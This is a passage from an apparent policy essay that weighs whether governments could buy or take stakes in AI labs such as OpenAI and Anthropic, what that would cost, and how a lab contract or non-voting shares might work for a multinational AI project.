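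Governments could also buy the labs or take stakes in them. Buying all of OpenAI, at the $1.4 trillion valuation it has been seeking, and all of Anthropic would cost about $3.3 trillion, or roughly eight years of an Apollo-sized budget for the nine founding countries. A small stake is affordable but gives little control. CoinGape reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the American government 5 percent, and that Trump said he "might" take stakes in the labs, as the government did with Intel. The government has no seat on Intel's board.

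Offering a lab a contract to build the project's models, as MacAskill proposes, would cost less. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy non-voting shares in the project. The offer would appeal most to a lab that was already falling behind, such as xAI. The leading lab would have the least reason to accept, and if it refused, governments would still have to outcompete it, cut off its chips or ban its training.
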